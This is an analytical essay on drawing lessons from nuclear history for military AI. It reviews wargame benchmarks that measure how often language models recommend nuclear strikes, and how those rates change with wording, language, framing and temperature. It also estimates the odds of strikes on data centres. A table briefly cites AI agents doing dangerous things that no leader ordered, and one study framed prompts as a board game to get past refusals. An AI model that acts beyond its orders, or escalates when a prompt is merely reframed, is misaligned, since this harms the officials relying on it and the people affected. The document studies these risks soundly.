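Whether AI models readily use nuclear weapons depends heavily on how researchers ask. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt five times to each of eight models. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but chose to use them in less than 2 per cent.

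Payne's figure of 95 per cent is higher partly because it counts games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once (1 − 0.98^31). A tendency that looks negligible in a questionnaire could therefore be dangerous in a long crisis. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the rules, the stories and the models.

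In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country in the last round of an invented strategy game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, nobody could retaliate, and the models were told that the leadership expected to win. Launching guaranteed victory in every version, including one in which the country would have won anyway. Rates of nuclear use ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the model, the situation and the language of the instructions.

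GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies.

| Test | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence*, open-ended | Leads a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | Leads a country for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Picks one of five responses for a named country | Under 2% of answers |
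| Touchent | Advises in the final round, with no possible retaliation | 93–100% of answers |

This evidence doesn't justify calling GPT-5.2 a hawk or a dove, because the tests differ in what victory requires, what the rival can do and whether the model treats the exercise as a board game. Touchent chose the board-game format partly because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

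#### Wording, language and settings

Small changes to a single test can matter almost as much. Touchent wrote the same instructions in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese and ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two countries were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. But five of the nine models launched nearly every time in every language.

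Touchent then separated the language of the instructions from the language in which Claude was told to reason.

| Language of the instructions | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The top row uses the same English text, so an inaccurate translation can't explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent. In Japanese, the model more often brought up moral costs that were not in the instructions. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and its survivors may have shaped these associations, though nobody outside the company can inspect the training data. Oddly, telling the model in English to reason in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

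Models can also give different answers when only the order of the options changes. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model's five answers to a prompt all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the model chose a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. An official who asked only once would not know that the model might answer differently the next time.

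The models' choices also depended on the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. When China had the leading role, a quarter of the responses that the researchers examined mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, so the choice of country mattered more than the pressure to escalate.

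The format can also hide moderate answers. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing to cooperate if certain conditions were met. Payne's models never made a concession, but they also couldn't write their own terms for a settlement.

Elbaum and Panter are more optimistic about this sensitivity. They repeated a simplified version of Rivera's wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, and tried several ways of reducing its escalation. They ran each version ten times. A higher score means more escalation.

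| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less random answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking it to balance its aims against the risks before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter made the model's answers less random by lowering its *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. With the de-escalation prompt, the model also stopped using nuclear weapons, which it had rarely used before. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

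Their experiment shows that a user can make a model less aggressive with almost no effort, but the score ignores whether the nations achieved their aims, so it doesn't measure whether the resulting advice is good. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model. A user can presumably also make a model more aggressive with a single sentence, and an official who already wants to attack may write that sentence without noticing.

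### Predicting leaders and predicting advisers

Simulations with AI could help predict what human leaders would do in a crisis and what AI systems would advise them to do. The evidence for each use has different weaknesses.

A model's behavior in a simulation is poor evidence of how human leaders would behave, because its training data includes accounts of the same crises the analyst has studied. The data also includes work by Schelling and the other theorists whose ideas the simulation is supposed to test. Payne's game increased this overlap because its two fictional leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. One is young, Harvard-educated and worried about looking weak after early setbacks abroad, and the other is an older party boss from a humble background who likes dramatic gestures. Payne also based their countries' forces on the period from 1958 to 1962.

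He defends the design by pointing out that each model played both leaders and that the models behaved very differently. This shows that the historical hints did not fully determine the models' behavior. But when a model behaves as a theory of the Cold War predicts, it may be repeating the theory.

We can apply the formula used earlier for Khrushchev's decision to this problem. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a theory is true of human leaders. A model trained on text about the theory might have a 90 per cent chance of behaving as the theory predicts if the theory is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false. Seeing the model behave that way would raise the probability that the theory is true only from 50 to 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but realistic values for the two chances would probably also be close together. A result that differs from the historical record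 isn't much more informative, since the difference may come from the game's rules or the absence of fear.

A more independent test would use crises that ended after the model's training, disguised the way Green and Armstrong disguised their conflicts, and compare the model's forecasts with the actual decisions. Having experts play the same games would also help. Lamparth and colleagues did this, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did. Until researchers show that models can predict decisions they haven't read about, a thousand AI games are better for suggesting explanations of a crisis than for choosing between them.

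A model's exposure to Cold War books matters much less when the aim is to predict how AI advisers will behave. If armed forces use a model that learned from those books, evaluators need to find the habits it picked up from them. But they have to test the system officials will use. AI companies have already replaced the models in Payne's tournament with newer ones, and a military version may have different instructions, documents and settings. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. Given the results on language and deadlines, the tests should include the languages the system's users speak and the time pressure they would face.

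Payne's results support the concern that a model can appear restrained in one evaluation and recommend nuclear strikes in another. An armed force that approved a model after a single reassuring test would therefore be taking a serious risk. War on the Rocks notes that the study is more cautious than most of the headlines about it, some of which treated it as proof of the broader claim that military AI will inevitably create new routes to escalation.

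Even if researchers could perfectly predict an AI's advice, they wouldn't know whether the official receiving it would overrule the AI or follow it out of automation bias. To learn which is more likely, they would need to run wargames in which the AI advises officials, and vary what it recommends.

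## Deciding whether a lesson transfers and how to state it

A lesson from a past crisis transfers to military AI if what caused the outcome then would have the same effect now. Wargames can sometimes help test this, but more often an analyst has to judge it from the historical evidence.

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to judging an analogy by counting similarities, because the result depends on how one counts. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 90 per cent chance that the second will share any other property of the first. But someone comparing Cuba with Taiwan could treat "a small island close to a great power" as one similarity or as three, which would change the percentage.

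The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a better method in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*. He first asks what connects the known features of the source case to its outcome. This connection, which he calls the *prior association*, determines which features matter. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target case, a requirement he calls the *potential for generalization*. The argument fails if the target case is known to lack a feature that matters.

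The encyclopedia illustrates this with geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that among boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. If a rectangle's sides are *s* + *d* and *s* − *d*, its area is *s*² − *d*², which is largest when *d* is zero. The proof works because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, and this is also true of three positive numbers. The areas of the three faces that meet at a corner of a box add up to half its surface area, and their product is the square of its volume. The volume is therefore largest when the faces are equal, as in a cube. The number of other similarities between rectangles and boxes doesn't matter.

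### Four questions to ask of a lesson

Historians can't prove what caused a crisis to end as it did, but they can ask similar questions.

1. What caused the outcome in the source case, and how good is the evidence?
2. Do the conditions that this cause needed also hold in the target?
3. Would any known difference cancel or reverse the effect?
4. Does the lesson survive a second case and a rival reading of the history?

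Bartha's account covers the questions about causes, conditions and differences. A historical lesson also needs to be checked against other cases and readings, because several explanations can fit a single crisis. The table applies all four questions to two lessons from Cuba.

| | A secret concession would end an AI crisis | AI systems may do dangerous things that no leader ordered |
|---|---|---|
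| Cause | Doubtful, since Khrushchev had probably decided to retreat before he heard the offer | Clear, since Kennedy didn't know that Maultsby was over Soviet territory |
| Conditions | The rival must be able to check the concession, as Khrushchev could in Turkey | The systems must be able to act before officials notice, as OpenAI's agents did |
| Differences | A government could restart AI training more easily and secretly than it could return missiles | A company can shut down its agents quickly, but only once it knows what they are doing |
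| Other cases and readings | American military pressure may explain the retreat better | Japanese officers acted without orders in 1931, though the accidents of 1962 did not lead to war |

The lesson about concessions is doubtful even for the original crisis, because the concession may not have caused the outcome. The lesson about acts that no one ordered is much better supported, as long as it is stated as a prediction of danger rather than of war.

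The philosopher John Norton doubts that general tests like these can show whether an analogy is sound. His example is Galileo, who saw points of light on the moon just beyond the edge of the sunlit part and concluded that they were mountaintops. The inference was sound because shadows form in the same way on the moon as on the earth, which Galileo could not have learned from a rule about analogies. Norton is right that an analogy's soundness depends mostly on the facts. But crises have no equivalent of the laws of optics, so an analyst needs some way of deciding which facts to look for.

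### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Critics of the nuclear comparison mostly point to differences between the two technologies. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives three. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear technology matters to international politics mainly because of the bomb. AI also has no scarce ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer. Finally, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Other critics add that private companies build most AI and that software would be hard for inspectors to monitor.

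Hatz accepts these differences but replies that they don't make the comparison useless. The 43 works in the review also use nuclear history in ways that require less similarity between the two cases. They draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, which help people describe a rivalry precisely even where it differs from the Cold War, and for warnings about approaches that failed. They also use it to widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving an international body control over all dangerous nuclear work.

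That proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, shows that a warning from history can depend on similarity between past and present as much as any other prediction does. According to one work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Another also points to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. A more generous plan for AI might succeed if unfairness was the problem, but it would fail too if governments won't hand over control of their most important technology. An analyst has to know which cause mattered before using the failure as a warning.

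As Hatz says, a different kind of warning does need less similarity between the past case and AI. This kind relies on a difference between them. If nuclear inspection worked because inspectors could measure uranium, and AI has nothing similar to measure, then copying nuclear inspection probably won't work.

The review is better evidence of how scholars use the comparison than of how well it works. Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI and left out those that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Most of the 43 works therefore come from people who already thought nuclear history offered lessons for AI.

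Each objection is strong against some uses of the comparison and weak against others.

| Objection | Use it defeats | Use that survives |
|---|---|---|
| AI is general-purpose | Restricting all AI as treaties restrict nuclear weapons | Studying particular military uses, such as AI in early warning |
| Companies build it | Assuming that a government can stop its country's AI work as easily as its own weapons programme | Studying how presidents respond to a rival's threatening new technology |
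| It is hard to verify | Copying treaties that depend on counting weapons | Studying how rivals behave when they can't count each other's weapons, as in the missile gap |
| Its value grows gradually | Expecting one decisive moment, like the first Soviet nuclear test | Studying fears of slow decline |

Nuclear history can still widen the options people consider. Regardless of how AI works, the Baruch Plan shows that an American government could propose giving up a great deal of control, though not that such a proposal would succeed.

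The objection that AI's value arrives gradually matters most for preventive attack, because a slow shift in power gives a government less reason to attack. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea unproven.

Some objections also oversimplify nuclear history, such as the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose because governments disagreed about where that line was. They drew it through years of political and technical negotiation, and settled for the controls that states would accept rather than the most reliable ones. This history makes the lack of a clear line in AI look less unusual,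 and nuclear controls look less like a finished model that governments could copy.

#### Choosing a model when AI is still changing

The RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and argues that the choice between them depends on what AI turns out to be.

| If AI turns out to be | The most useful model is | Because |
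|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can control | Nuclear technology | Governments can monitor the equipment and have a shared reason to do so |
| Low-risk | The internet | Private bodies can agree on most of the standards |
| Dangerous but cheap to build | Genetic engineering | Controls on equipment may fail, so shared rules among researchers matter more |

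Encryption serves mainly as a warning. The US government restricted exports of encryption products but could not stop people from spreading the software and the knowledge behind it. Genetic engineering offers some hope, because in the 1970s scientists worldwide paused certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. But unlike AI researchers, they were a fairly small community that broadly agreed on the risks.

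Vermeer writes about governing AI, but the same approach helps with crises. If only a few enormous data centres can produce the most dangerous AI, past attacks on nuclear reactors are relevant to whether a rival would bomb those data centres. If ordinary computers can produce it, bombing a data centre would achieve little. Different AI systems may fit different cases at the same time, so an analyst should specify which kind of AI a lesson is about.

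### Would either country bomb the other's data centres?

Mazarr points out that great powers have sometimes launched preventive wars, as do Rendall and colleagues. To apply this to AI, an analyst needs to know how often they have done so.

The question also needs exact terms. Suppose the question is whether the United States or China will physically strike AI data centres on the other's territory by the end of 2035, mainly to keep the other from gaining a decisive lead. Attacks by missiles, bombs, drones or commandos count, but cyberattacks don't. Neither does a strike during a war that began for another reason, such as a war over Taiwan.

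That last exclusion matters because data centres are already targets in war. In October 2026 a Ukrainian company said its drones had disabled parts of a 63-megawatt data centre in Russia's Kaluga region, the largest owned by the technology company Yandex (Xinhua, *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities*, 2026). Iranian drones have also hit Amazon data centres during Iran's war with the United States (Tangermann, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026).

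Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine from striking its data centres. Sources differ on the motive. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* says the strikes were apparently aimed at Russian AI, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* calls them retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's own data centres. Either way, Ukraine was already at war and had much less to lose by striking than Washington or Beijing would have in peacetime.

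#### Two sets of past cases

A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to work out how often something happens. *Revenge of the Experts* (Rao 2026) shows how much the result depends on which cases are counted. Most pairs of countries almost never fight, so counting every pair would make any war look nearly impossible. But among international crises since 1945, 17 per cent reached full-scale war. About 61 per cent of crises that began with violence led to serious clashes or war, compared with 19 per cent of those that began with non-violent military moves such as mobilisation.

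For strikes on data centres, one possible reference class is cases in which a great power feared another's new nuclear forces. In five examples, the United States feared the first Soviet atomic bomb, the Soviet build-up of the early 1950s, the missile gap, the missiles in Cuba and the first Chinese bomb. In a sixth, the Soviet Union feared China's arsenal in 1969. None of the six led to a strike on the feared weapons.

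The other class is peacetime attacks on the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons, including attacks that governments considered but abandoned. Three of the ten cases were actual attacks, on Iraq, Syria and Iran. Fuhrmann describes the other seven, pairs of countries in which one considered attacking the other but held back.

A simple formula, known as the rule of succession, turns these counts into estimates. If something happened *k* times in *n* cases, the estimated chance that it will happen in the next case is:

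*(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

The formula in effect adds one case with a strike and one without, so a short run of peaceful cases does not produce an estimate of zero.

| Cases | Number of cases | Strikes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers' fears | 6 | 0 | 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% |
| The same, counting the four American–Soviet cases as one | 3 | 0 | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Great powers' fears, plus Ukraine's strikes on Russia | 7 | 1 | 2 ÷ 9 = 22% |
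| Nuclear programmes | 10 | 3 | 4 ÷ 12 = 33% |

The same history can therefore give 12.5 or 33 per cent, depending on what the analyst counts. The figure for nuclear programmes is probably too high, because governments can hide abandoned plans more easily than air raids. The great-power figure also depends heavily on the formula's starting assumption that the chance of a strike is 50 per cent before the analyst looks at any cases. An analyst who started at 10 per cent, and gave that guess as much weight as two cases, would get 0.2 ÷ 8, or 2.5 per cent.

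#### Adjusting for the differences

These figures give the chance of a strike each time a government faces such a threat, so they are only a starting point. The analyst then has to consider how AI differs from the past cases.

The most important difference is that both the United States and China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons before 1949, and China had none when American officials considered attacking it. A government also has less reason to bomb a rival's AI facilities if a cyberattack might delay the rival's AI with less risk.

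Other differences make a strike more likely. A decisive lead in AI could threaten a rival more than one new kind of missile did. Hendrycks and colleagues write that above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that burying them could raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that the security needed to stop spies would probably concentrate AI development in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

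An analyst can express each difference as a multiplier on the odds of a strike. The multipliers below are invented, and so is the 50 per cent chance that one of the two governments will come to believe, by the end of 2035, that the other is about to gain a decisive lead.

| | Starting from great powers' fears | Starting from nuclear programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 to 7 (12.5%) | 1 to 2 (33%) |
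| Both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons | × 0.3 | × 0.1 |
| A cyberattack is an alternative | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| The feared lead could be decisive | × 2 | × 1 |
| Data centres are exposed | × 1.5 | × 1 |
| Odds after adjustment | 0.45 to 7 (6%) | 0.05 to 2 (2.4%) |
| Multiplied by a 50% chance that the fear arises | 3% | 1.2% |

The multipliers differ between the columns because the past cases differ. Iraq and Syria could do far less to Israel than China could do to the United States, so the adjustment for retaliation is larger. Israel already thought its survival was at stake, and the reactors it bombed were also exposed, so those rows need no adjustment.

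The nuclear-programme cases began with the higher figure but ended with the lower one, which leaves a central estimate of about 2 per cent. If retaliation deters more strongly (× 0.1 in the great-power column) and the fear has only a 25 per cent chance of arising, the estimate falls to about 0.5 per cent. If retaliation deters less (× 0.6) and the fear has an 80 per cent chance of arising, it rises to about 9 per cent. A reasonable range is therefore 0.5 to 9 per cent, though the inputs are invented and someone who rejected them could defend a different range. The low central estimate fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the absolute probability of a preventive war is low.

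The estimate is most sensitive to whether leaders believe in nuclear deterrence. If a government thought its AI could disarm the rival or stop the rival's missiles, the adjustment for retaliation would disappear. In the great-power column, the chance of a strike once the fear had arisen would rise from 6 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Delaney's estimates are much higher. Multiplying the first two gives a 42 per cent chance that fear of American superintelligence would lead China to delay American AI. But Delaney assumes the United States is developing superintelligence alone, and counts cyberattacks and other sabotage as well as physical strikes. Someone could accept the 42 per cent figure and still think bombing a data centre is very unlikely.

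### Why a convincing analogy may be weak evidence

An estimate of 2 per cent is less memorable than a comparison with Munich or Cuba. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) tested how much such comparisons persuade people. In three experiments, 4,444 American adults read about an imaginary foreign crisis and the president's response, and some also read a historical analogy the president used to justify the decision.

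In one scenario, China was building a military base in Panama and the president ordered a naval blockade. Everyone given that scenario read about the same blockade, but only some read that the president had compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis. In another, China invaded Taiwan and the president invoked Munich to justify a strong military response.

On average across the three experiments, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points, and the share who saw good qualities in the president by 14.2 points. The analogies therefore improved people's view of the president more than their view of the policy.

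Two analogies had no clear effect. The president ordered a limited strike on Iran's nuclear facilities and cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to overthrow the Iranian government. Blair and colleagues suggest that these analogies were less persuasive because they were reasons to reject a different policy and did not directly support the strike.

The comparison group in most of the experiments heard no justification, so part of the effect may come from giving any sensible reason. The last experiment, which repeated the Taiwan scenario, supports this. The Munich analogy worked better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no better than the advice of government experts.

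In the experiments, mentioning Munich gave people no new facts about China's plans, yet it made them more confident in the president's response. Leaders can therefore gain support with an analogy whether or not the lesson transfers. The experiments did not compare good analogies with bad ones, so we can't tell from them whether people would notice the difference. But an analyst who finds a comparison convincing has good reason to check what it adds to the evidence before relying on it.

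### Writing down the result

A short written statement can make that check easier. For data centres, it might read as follows.

- **Claim:** There is about a 2 per cent chance, with a range of 0.5 to 9 per cent, that the United States or China will physically strike the other's AI data centres by the end of 2035, mainly to prevent a decisive lead.
- **Cause:** Great powers that feared a rival's new weapons have held back, probably in part because a strike could have started a much more damaging war.
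- **Conditions:** Both countries must still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and their leaders must believe it.
- **Strongest difference:** No earlier weapon threatened to give one country a lasting lead in so many fields at once.
- **What would change the estimate:** It should rise if leaders come to think that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence, or if one country moves its most important AI work to a single site. It should fall if ordinary computers become good enough to produce the most dangerous AI.

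The analyst should also publish the table of adjustments, so that a reader who disagrees with one number can change it and see how the result changes.

The same approach can improve an analogy that claims too much. Hendrycks and colleagues head one section of their paper "MAIM Is the Default Regime", using the initials of mutual assured AI malfunction. The heading implies that rivals already deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. A more careful version would be:

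If the United States or China seems close to a monopoly on superintelligence, the other will probably try to sabotage its AI projects. Fear of sabotage might also discourage a country from seeking a monopoly, as fear of retaliation discouraged the superpowers from attacking each other during the Cold War. This works only if the leading country expects its rival to notice its progress in time and delay it for long enough to matter. The biggest difference from the Cold War is that AI progress is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. The argument would be stronger if a government slowed its own AI project because it feared sabotage, and weaker if a sabotaged project recovered within weeks.

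Whether countries will attempt sabotage is a separate question from whether fear of sabotage will stop them racing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Stuxnet is good evidence that states will sabotage a rival's technology, but poor evidence that sabotage makes the rival give up, because Iran replaced the damaged machines and went on enriching uranium.
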